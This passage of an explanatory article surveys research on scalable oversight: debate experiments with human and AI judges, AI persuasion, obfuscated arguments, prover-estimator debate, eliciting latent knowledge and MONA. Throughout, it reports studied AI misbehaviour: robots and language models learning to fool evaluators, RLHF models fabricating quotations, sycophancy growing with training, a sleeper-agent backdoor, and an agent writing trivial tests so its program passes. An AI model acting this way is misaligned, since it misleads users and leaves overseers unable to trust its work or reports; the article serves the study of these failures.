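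Each judge chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

| What the judges used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

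Both gains from debate were statistically significant, but the first is less impressive than it looks. With two answers to choose from, judges who became confused and guessed would have improved from 41.3% to 50%. The judges in the consultancy condition also started higher, so they had less room to improve. After the arguments, judges in the debate condition did about 9 percentage points better than those in the consultancy condition.

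After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a different question on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The result for voting fits Irving and Askell's point that a majority vote can turn weakly good judgments into stronger ones and weakly bad judgments into worse ones. If each of five judges is independently right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 64% of the time. If each is right only 41.3% of the time, the majority is right about 34% of the time. Like amplification, voting doesn't correct biases the judges share. Carro and colleagues cite recent theoretical work showing that shared biases could let dishonest debaters win, and that more varied juries might reduce the risk.

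These are the most encouraging results with human judges so far, but the debaters had not trained to win them over. The study therefore tested whether debate helps judges when neither debater has had much practice exploiting the judges' weaknesses.

### AI judges and training

Developers can't ask a person to judge every debate in training, so they may use a weaker AI model instead. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with such judges. When they gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

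Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for mixed results. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker judge decide whether it was right. The judge could see the whole problem. They scored the judges' accuracy, giving equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Debate improved this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

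Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objection without verifying it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no difference.

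Training is a harder test because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which did not see the official solutions, judged whether each answer was correct. In ordinary training on this AI feedback, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking.

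In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If six of eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, but that was only two percentage points. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers would not know when to stop training on a task with no answer key, so a method whose accuracy soon declines is risky.

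Kenton and colleagues also found that honesty does not always win by default. Without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every debate because the judge favored long ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws properly. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

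When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver rebut the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because they had not trained their critics to win, and a solver needs rebuttals more when the critic has learned to mislead.

### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policies and were paid to prepare, spending an average of eight hours on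 it.

The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. Across the experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

This study measured persuasion by an AI that nobody was there to rebut, not adversarial debate. The policy questions also had no known correct answers, so the results can't show whether it is easier to persuade people of truths or of falsehoods. In a debate, a persuasive liar would face an equally persuasive opponent. But the study still gives a reason to worry about debates in which the opponent fails to find the flaw or the judge's own bias favors the lie.

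Hackenburg and colleagues also found that much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. In a follow-up, they made the AI write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, much like the human debaters. It then did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching.

Word limits may therefore save a judge's time and also stop either side from winning just by saying more, which the untrained judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment would have allowed. But they put the honest debater at a disadvantage when a false claim takes far fewer words to state than to refute.

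### Arguments too long to check

Even with a careful judge, an honest debater can lose if they can't find the flaw in their opponent's argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers prevented many of these tactics by changing the rules. For example, a debater could question a copy of their opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. If the opponent had since changed what they meant, the copy's answers would reveal the change.

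They found no fix for another tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps are false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has been able to find. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$ and none larger than $X$. At least one of these claims must be false. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors but can't tell which claim is false without finding one. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in each half himself.

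Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this trick. They were more concerned about the physics debates, in which they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picked a plausible subclaim that might well be true even if the debater's answer was wrong. The argument soon contained many claims that sounded reasonable, some of them false in ways that were hard to locate.

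A judge may be unable to tell a long false argument from a long honest one. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and a single mistake, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument may also have hundreds of steps, and the dishonest debater can insist that one of them must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for random checks to work, or when its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

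The same problem affects iterated amplification, which also relies on breaking a question into parts. It also weakens the comparison with PSPACE, because debaters with unlimited computing power would find every flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate

An earlier theoretical reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form people could judge, including every step nobody disputes. For a large program, they would have to document how and why each piece of code works.

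Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids this by changing what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true, individually and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities were wrong in the direction she said, and loses if they were wrong in the other direction.

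Suppose Alice's conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but also says that one of them is certainly false, so her conclusion is false. Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low. If it is true, she gains 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

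Alice can't gain by hiding the flaw where even she can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities in general, using somewhat more computation than Alice. His workload grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

For an honest Alice to win, her argument must meet two conditions. She must be able to answer every subquestion it contains. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

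$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\epsilon,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. She would be wrong only if a quarter of the favorable studies had critical flaws, which gives $\rho = 4$. The argument with ten essential subclaims has $\rho = 10$, since a 10% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to fail.

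Stability also affects how strongly the protocol rewards honesty. If Alice can break her claim down through $d$ levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $d = 3$, this minimum is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ but only 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. A model might have trouble learning from such a small reward during training.

If a true argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it. Bob can still defeat a false argument, so this failure makes the system less useful but not less safe. However, it puts some knowledge that Barnes and Christiano hoped to reach out of reach, such as well-founded expert intuitions that can't be broken into small, checkable steps.

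The proof also assumes that the person judges the final claim correctly, so it addresses the problem of debaters who can't find a flaw but not that of judges who fail to recognize one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem after the first version, and the statement here follows their July 2026 revision.

### Debate in a safety case

The alignment research of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, includes debate. Irving worked on prover-estimator debate while he was at the institute, and Carro and colleagues credit it with suggesting in 2025 that debates might need several judges. Some of its researchers also worked on the persuasion study, which is relevant to how far those judges can be trusted.

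Developers can use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 sketch of such a case by Buhl and colleagues, in which developers train a system through debate and argue that this has made it honest. The argument depends on debate giving a trustworthy training signal, on training trying enough strategies to find the honest ones and settling on good ones, and on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

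Elasky and colleagues tested a small part of the first requirement, whether debate helps a weaker judge recognize correct answers. Their results support the claim that it does for three of five pairs of models, on problems whose answers a computer can check. A safety case would also have to show that debate helps on questions without an answer key, where a judge's mistakes are much harder to detect.

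## What happens when the overseer is mistaken

Researchers designed amplification and debate to reduce an overseer's mistakes, but some will remain, and training can reward a model for exploiting them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. People compared pairs of short videos and picked the one in which the robot looked closer to succeeding, and the robot was trained on these choices. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made the evaluators think it was grasping the object when it wasn't.

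The same method had worked well for a backflip, which a simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. Anyone can recognize a backflip on video, but it is hard to judge depth from a single camera. The researchers fixed the grasping task by adding thick white lines to the scene to show depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and understood which mistake people were making.

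The Boltzmann formula, the usual model of human error, would not have exposed the trick, because it allows only for random noise and these evaluators all saw the same misleading view. If nine in ten of them prefer the hand in front of the object to a clumsy but genuine attempt, the formula with $\beta = 1$ assigns the trick a reward $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, higher than that of the genuine attempt. Asking more people would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

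An approval-directed agent seems to need no model of the overseer's errors because it treats the overseer's approval as the standard, and by that standard the robot succeeded. Anyone who says the robot failed is treating approval as evidence of something else, here, of whether the hand is holding the object, and so needs an account of when people approve of things that are not what they appear to be.

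### Answers that became harder to judge

Language models can learn a similar trick from RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, small for the time. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

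For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

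They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per judgment and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
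|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They tried at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

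The training changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Before it, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. Afterward, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it fabricated quotations containing statistics about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read and less likely to contain the errors people look for first. One passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

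When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

Training changed how often people were fooled in these results, so a correction based on mistakes measured at the start would be out of date by the end. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and evaluators approve 90% of those. If they also approve 41.0% of the wrong answers, as in the first row before training, an approved answer has about a 69% chance of being right. If they approve 65.1% of the wrong answers, as they did after training, the chance falls to about 58%.

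The experiment covered only two tasks, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. Its percentages come from two small 2024 models and aren't estimates for the much more capable systems of 2026.

### Agreement as a way to win approval

More recent evidence from different kinds of tests suggests that the underlying problem persists. In 2026, for example, Kenton and colleagues' Gemini model learned to give wrong answers that its AI judge accepted. Other evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false.

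In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts this episode. It also describes an earlier analysis of human comparison data, in which Sharma and colleagues found that the people comparing responses were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs.

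A modest preference of this kind can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when training pushes a model toward higher rewards while holding it close to its original behavior. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a false belief earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Their analysis then gives

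$$\frac{P_k(\text{agree})}{P_k(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_0(\text{agree})}{P_0(\text{correct})}\; e^{\,k\,(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})},$$

where $P_0$ is the model's behavior before training, $P_k$ is its behavior afterward, and $k$ measures how hard the training pushes.

Evaluators' slight preference for flattery can make a model flatter almost everyone. Suppose evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, the difference in reward is then $\ln 1.5$, so each unit of $k$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time will do so 27% of the time at $k = 1$, 65% at $k = 5$ and 94% at $k = 10$.

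By the same formula, the danger is smaller when a model almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with, because training has little to amplify. Real rewards also vary from answer to answer, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect as training optimizes more strongly for reward. In their experiments, reward models often favored agreement, and this shifted the trained models' behavior in every setup they considered.

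They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This is an error model for one particular mistake. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so measuring it requires someone to know which beliefs are false.

Training on preferences doesn't increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared public models before and after such training and found no significant rise in faked answers.

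Sycophancy also makes an overseer's corrections less useful. When a person asks a model to reconsider, the model may treat the request as evidence that its first answer was wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may therefore defer to someone who is mistaken, and that an observer couldn't distinguish this from a genuine correction. It suggests training models to keep their answers when they are confident.

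A machine can disagree with its overseer about the facts without becoming harder to control. It can stop when told to and still report that the overseer appears to be mistaken. If it changes its report to match the overseer's opinion, the overseer loses the information they need to decide whether stopping was right.

### Crediting what the evaluator believed

Developers may be able to learn from mistaken feedback if they know what the evaluator thought was happening. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting approval as a response to what the person believed the machine had done, rather than what it actually did. Their method keeps the feedback at full weight, while Horter and colleagues' method gives less weight to comparisons that seem biased.

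Lang and Forré describe behavior by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. (They call the object in OpenAI's experiment a ball.) Each feature has an unknown reward, which measures how much the evaluator likes it. Let $x$ list the features the behavior really had, $b$ the features the evaluator believed it had, and $r$ the rewards. Then

$$\text{feedback} = b \cdot r, \qquad \text{true value} = x \cdot r.$$

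The evaluator is mistaken about the behavior when $b$ differs from $x$, but their likes and dislikes, $r$, are the same in both equations.

For the robot, take two features, "grasped" and "in front of the ball". The hand is in front of the ball without holding it, so $x = (0, 1)$. The evaluator thinks it has grasped the ball, so $b = (1, 0)$, and gives a score of 1. A naive learner assigns this score to what really happened:

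$$0 \cdot r_{\text{grasped}} + 1 \cdot r_{\text{front}} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad r_{\text{front}} = 1.$$

A learner with the right belief model assigns it to what the evaluator thought had happened:

$$1 \cdot r_{\text{grasped}} + 0 \cdot r_{\text{front}} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad r_{\text{grasped}} = 1.$$

The first learner will train the robot to repeat the trick, while the second has learned from the same mistaken score that the evaluator wants the ball grasped.

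### What the feedback leaves open

The second learner still has no information about what the evaluator thinks of a hand that is merely in front of the ball. Rewards of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ both predict the score of 1, but a robot trained on $(1, 5)$ would go back to holding its hand in front of the camera.

Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity. It is the set of all the ways the value of the machine's actual behavior could change if the rewards changed but all the feedback stayed the same. Here, any change to $r_{\text{front}}$ leaves the feedback the same, so the value of standing in front of the ball could be anything.

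One more video, filmed from the side, can show that the hand is not touching the ball, and the evaluator then gives a score of 0.

| Video | What happened | What the evaluator believed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | In front of the ball | Grasped | 1 |
| From the side | In front of the ball | In front of the ball | 0 |

The second score removes the remaining ambiguity by fixing $r_{\text{front}}$ at 0. The naive learner, however, sees the same behavior earn 1 and then 0, so its best fit is a reward of 0.5 for standing in front of the ball. Even if it later learns from genuine grasps that grasping is worth 1, a robot that succeeds at only 40% of its attempts will earn more from the trick than from trying to grasp the ball.

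Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears. A sufficient condition is that the real features of any possible behavior are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed at some point:

$$x = c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2 + \dots + c_n b_n.$$

The behavior's value is then the same weighted sum of the scores. For example, a hand that moves in front of the ball and then grasps it has the features $(1, 1)$. These features are the sum of the two beliefs in the table, so the behavior's value is $1 + 0 = 1$, even though the evaluator never watched this behavior.

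For completeness, the evaluator must sometimes recognize each feature that matters, but they don't have to be right about every video. The first video was useful even though they misjudged it. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person judges computer code and never notices a security flaw. Their scores contain no information about how much they dislike such flaws, and a learner might even conclude that flaws are good. Adding one program whose flaw the person notices removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss the flaw in another program.

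All this depends on the developers knowing what the evaluator believed. If they wrongly assume that the evaluator saw through the trick in the first video, they will conclude, like the naive learner, that the evaluator likes the trick. The score of 1 is consistent with the evaluator being fooled or with the evaluator liking the trick, just as a person's behavior is consistent with different pairs of planner and reward function. A model of the evaluator's beliefs therefore serves as a model of the errors in the evaluator's judgments.

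### Belief models that are good enough

Nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement with an idea they call covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the evaluator's true belief model and is also complete, any rewards that fit the feedback will give the right values, even if the developers never identify the evaluator's actual features.

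Suppose the robot has two hands and the developers' model has separate features for a left-handed and a right-handed grasp, while the evaluator thinks only in terms of "grasped". The developers' model covers the evaluator's because it can reproduce any opinion the evaluator could have by giving both kinds of grasp the same reward. But if every video shows the left hand, the developers can't infer the reward for a right-handed grasp from the scores. The evaluator's own model doesn't have this ambiguity. To resolve it, the developers need more videos or must know in advance that the evaluator doesn't care which hand the robot uses. Lang and Forré work through a similar case in which knowledge of such symmetries removes the ambiguity.

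They suggest building a covering model from a large AI model that developers have already trained on general data. Its internal activity would supply the features. The developers would need the model to represent both what happened and what the evaluator believed, and Lang and Forré offer three ways to get the second:

- Where the evaluator only lacks information, show the AI model exactly what the evaluator saw.
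- Where the evaluator also lacks understanding, instruct the model to think about the material as a typical human evaluator would.
- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might miss the same things as a person.

The first approach suits the robot hand. Developers would train the reward on the view from the evaluator's camera, then apply it to a full record of where the hand and ball were. The other two approaches are much less certain, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. An AI model can predict what a person would say without its internal activity resembling the person's beliefs. An early version of a model may also have different blind spots from a human, such as failing at arithmetic that an accountant could check.

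The work is theoretical and includes no experiments. It assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, and that the AI model is capable enough to represent everything the evaluator cares about. Developers might prefer to have such a model tell the evaluator what happened, but they would first have to make sure its answers were honest.

### The diamond and the camera

After his research on amplification and debate, Christiano worked on getting honest answers from AI systems. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people.

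Some of these actions might produce a good video by tampering with the camera's view. For example, a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because of the picture, its calculations must somehow represent the picture, and in that sense contain information about the theft that the video doesn't show. The problem is to make the system report that information.

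The obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. Developers train it on cases that people understand well, such as clumsy break-ins, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's calculations represent about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
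- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers when people can tell what happened. When a thief hides the theft with a picture that nobody could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. Training on cases people can judge therefore doesn't determine which one developers will get.

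Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people answer 10,000 training questions and get 1% of them wrong, the direct translator will disagree with them 100 times and be penalized for it, while a perfect human simulator will reproduce their mistakes and avoid the penalty. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free answers, to show that the problem exists even without such mistakes.

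Lang and Forré want to build something close to the human simulator, because they need to know what the evaluator believed in order to interpret the evaluator's approval. The simulator does harm in the vault because developers mistake its answers for a report of the facts.

### Improving the people who write the answers

Christiano and colleagues look for solutions by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation where it could produce a dishonest reporter. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if it has even one plausible failure.

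In one of the builder's proposals, AI assistants trained through amplification or debate, the methods of the previous two sections, help people understand the vault better. People might learn, for instance, how a certain pattern of signals can disable the camera. They can then stage break-ins that use this pattern and write correct answers about them, although an unaided person watching the video would notice nothing. A reporter that simulates an unaided person gets these questions wrong, so training now favors the direct translator, which answers them honestly and gets them right.

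The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person with the same AI assistants. This reporter also answers all the new training questions correctly. It differs from the direct translator only when a break-in relies on something that even people with assistants don't understand, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

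Such gaps may remain even if the builder proposes better assistants. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves its forecasts, whether or not anyone could explain it. The assistants have to help people reach the same knowledge through hypotheses, experiments and arguments that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does, which might take far more computation to train. If explaining what the predictor has learned takes 100 times as much computation as training it, most developers won't do it, and the gap will remain.

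This is a counterexample to a guarantee, and doesn't show that a real system would behave this way. It is still a serious limit on amplification and debate, because Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both work as well as anyone could hope, and even with that help a person can know less than the machine they oversee.

They also consider favoring simpler reporters, but with a large enough predictor this would favor the human simulator. A reporter that translates the predictor's concepts needs a longer dictionary as the predictor grows. That dictionary eventually becomes more complicated than the human simulator's model of how people think, which stays the same size.

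Another proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across similar cases. Two thefts might be identical except that in one, the picture in front of the camera later tears. A reporter that reports a theft only when the picture tears is probably describing what people can see. However, a dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent in every way people can check. Christiano and colleagues left open whether this would be harder than answering truthfully. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case.

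### How this compares with inferring goals

The two reporters pose much the same problem as the customer who always takes cake. In both cases, very different explanations fit the data, more data of the same kind does not help, and the simplest explanation can be wrong.

But the two reporters give different answers about an undetectable theft, and one of those answers is false. Different accounts of a person's values, by contrast, can agree about everything the person would ever do. To test a reporter, developers can stage thefts that fool the camera and then open the vault. If the reporter keeps reporting that the diamond is there when the vault is empty, the developers know it is not an honest translator.

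Researchers can also measure people's errors when the facts can be checked. Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes because they had an answer key. In the robot experiment, developers could ask evaluators whether the hand was holding the ball, separately from whether they approved, and compare the answers with a side-view recording. That would give them part of a belief model without assumptions about what the evaluators want. There is no comparable check for whether someone is better off watching another video or going to bed.

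This advantage lasts only as long as people can check. A good enough fake diamond would also fool the person who opens the vault. Developers have to assume that a reporter that is honest where they can check will also be honest where they can't. The human simulator is a counterexample to that assumption. Some checks also come too late, as when people need to know whether a factory is about to release something dangerous.

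Honest answers would also leave disagreements about values unresolved. Christiano and colleagues deliberately avoid the complexity and inconsistency of human values and ask only about plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They hope such facts would be enough for people, with AI help, to recognize futures in which humans are safe and still have their options open. The people living in those futures could then make the harder choices. If they are right, the overseer would need much less than a complete theory of what people want, but would still have to decide which options are worth protecting.

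### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Researchers have made some progress by examining a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Lang and Forré's survey of this work through early 2025 includes experiments in which a simple calculation on a model's internal activity could sometimes predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's own output was false. They note that these results have competing interpretations. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into features that people can often interpret. Both methods are steps toward a direct translator because they are meant to detect what the model represents rather than what a person would believe.

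Such a detector can work extremely well on one kind of deception and fail on another. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. Their detector compared the model's internal activity on true and false answers to a simple question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference to judge the model's programs. It scored 99.3% at picking out the flawed ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned during RLHF to mislead people.

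This has at least two possible explanations. The detector may have missed knowledge in the model, or the model may not have had that knowledge. A small model trained to sound convincing could produce arguments for a wrong answer without representing anywhere that it is wrong. In that case even a perfect direct translator would repeat the mistake, and the evaluators would need another way to find it, such as more time with the passage or a longer list of tests.

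## Approval as a training signal in reinforcement learning

Another way to deal with a mistaken overseer is to stop training from rewarding long plans that the overseer can't follow. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimizes only one step ahead, while an overseer judges how useful each step will be later. *MONA* names Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target.

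Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people understand to an area lit by a spotlight. Amplification and debate are meant to widen this area, while MONA is meant to remove an agent's incentive to use strategies outside it.

### Hacking in one step or several

Reward hacking happens when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the reward, as when an agent sets itself an easy exam and then passes it.

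Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step reward hacking more dangerous and harder to detect than the single-step kind. Early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A series of steps can also lead to new situations, where both the reward and people's judgment may be unreliable. A single step is less likely to cause these problems if designers keep the steps small.

Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the bad behavior, as OpenAI's researchers did when the robot hand fooled their evaluators. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody notices the bad behavior.

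### What the agent maximizes

In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the total of all the later rewards the agent can expect, where $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less. MONA leaves out the second term and maximizes

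$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways training can account for the future. Ordinary training passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible, so it can discover plans that no person thought of. Approval instead adds the overseer's judgment of an action's future value to the reward for that action. MONA uses only approval to account for the future, so an action that leads to later rewards in a way the overseer didn't foresee earns nothing extra in training. The agent still gets more reward if it makes its current action look better than it is.

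### An agent that sets its own exam

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, in a setup meant to represent work that people can only partly check. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the correct output. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

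Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They trained it on 649 problems, once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with MONA, using the same rewards both times. The grader's score for the tests served as approval, since good tests matter only for the program that comes later.

The reward for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. An invented example shows how the two methods can then reach opposite conclusions:

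| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Trivial | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it compares only the immediate rewards, 0.095 for the thorough tests and 0.090 for the trivial ones, so it favors the thorough tests. The agent then has to write a program that can pass them.

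After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was clearly hacking its reward. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. Every test was correct, and its program passed them all by returning any list unchanged. The MONA agent's program for the same problem sorted the list. Later in training, the agent with ordinary training tended to write programs that returned the same value whatever the input.

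The researchers then ran the programs on high-quality tests that the agents had not written. The MONA agent did much better on these tests although it had earned less of the reward that both agents trained on, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have picked the worse programmer.

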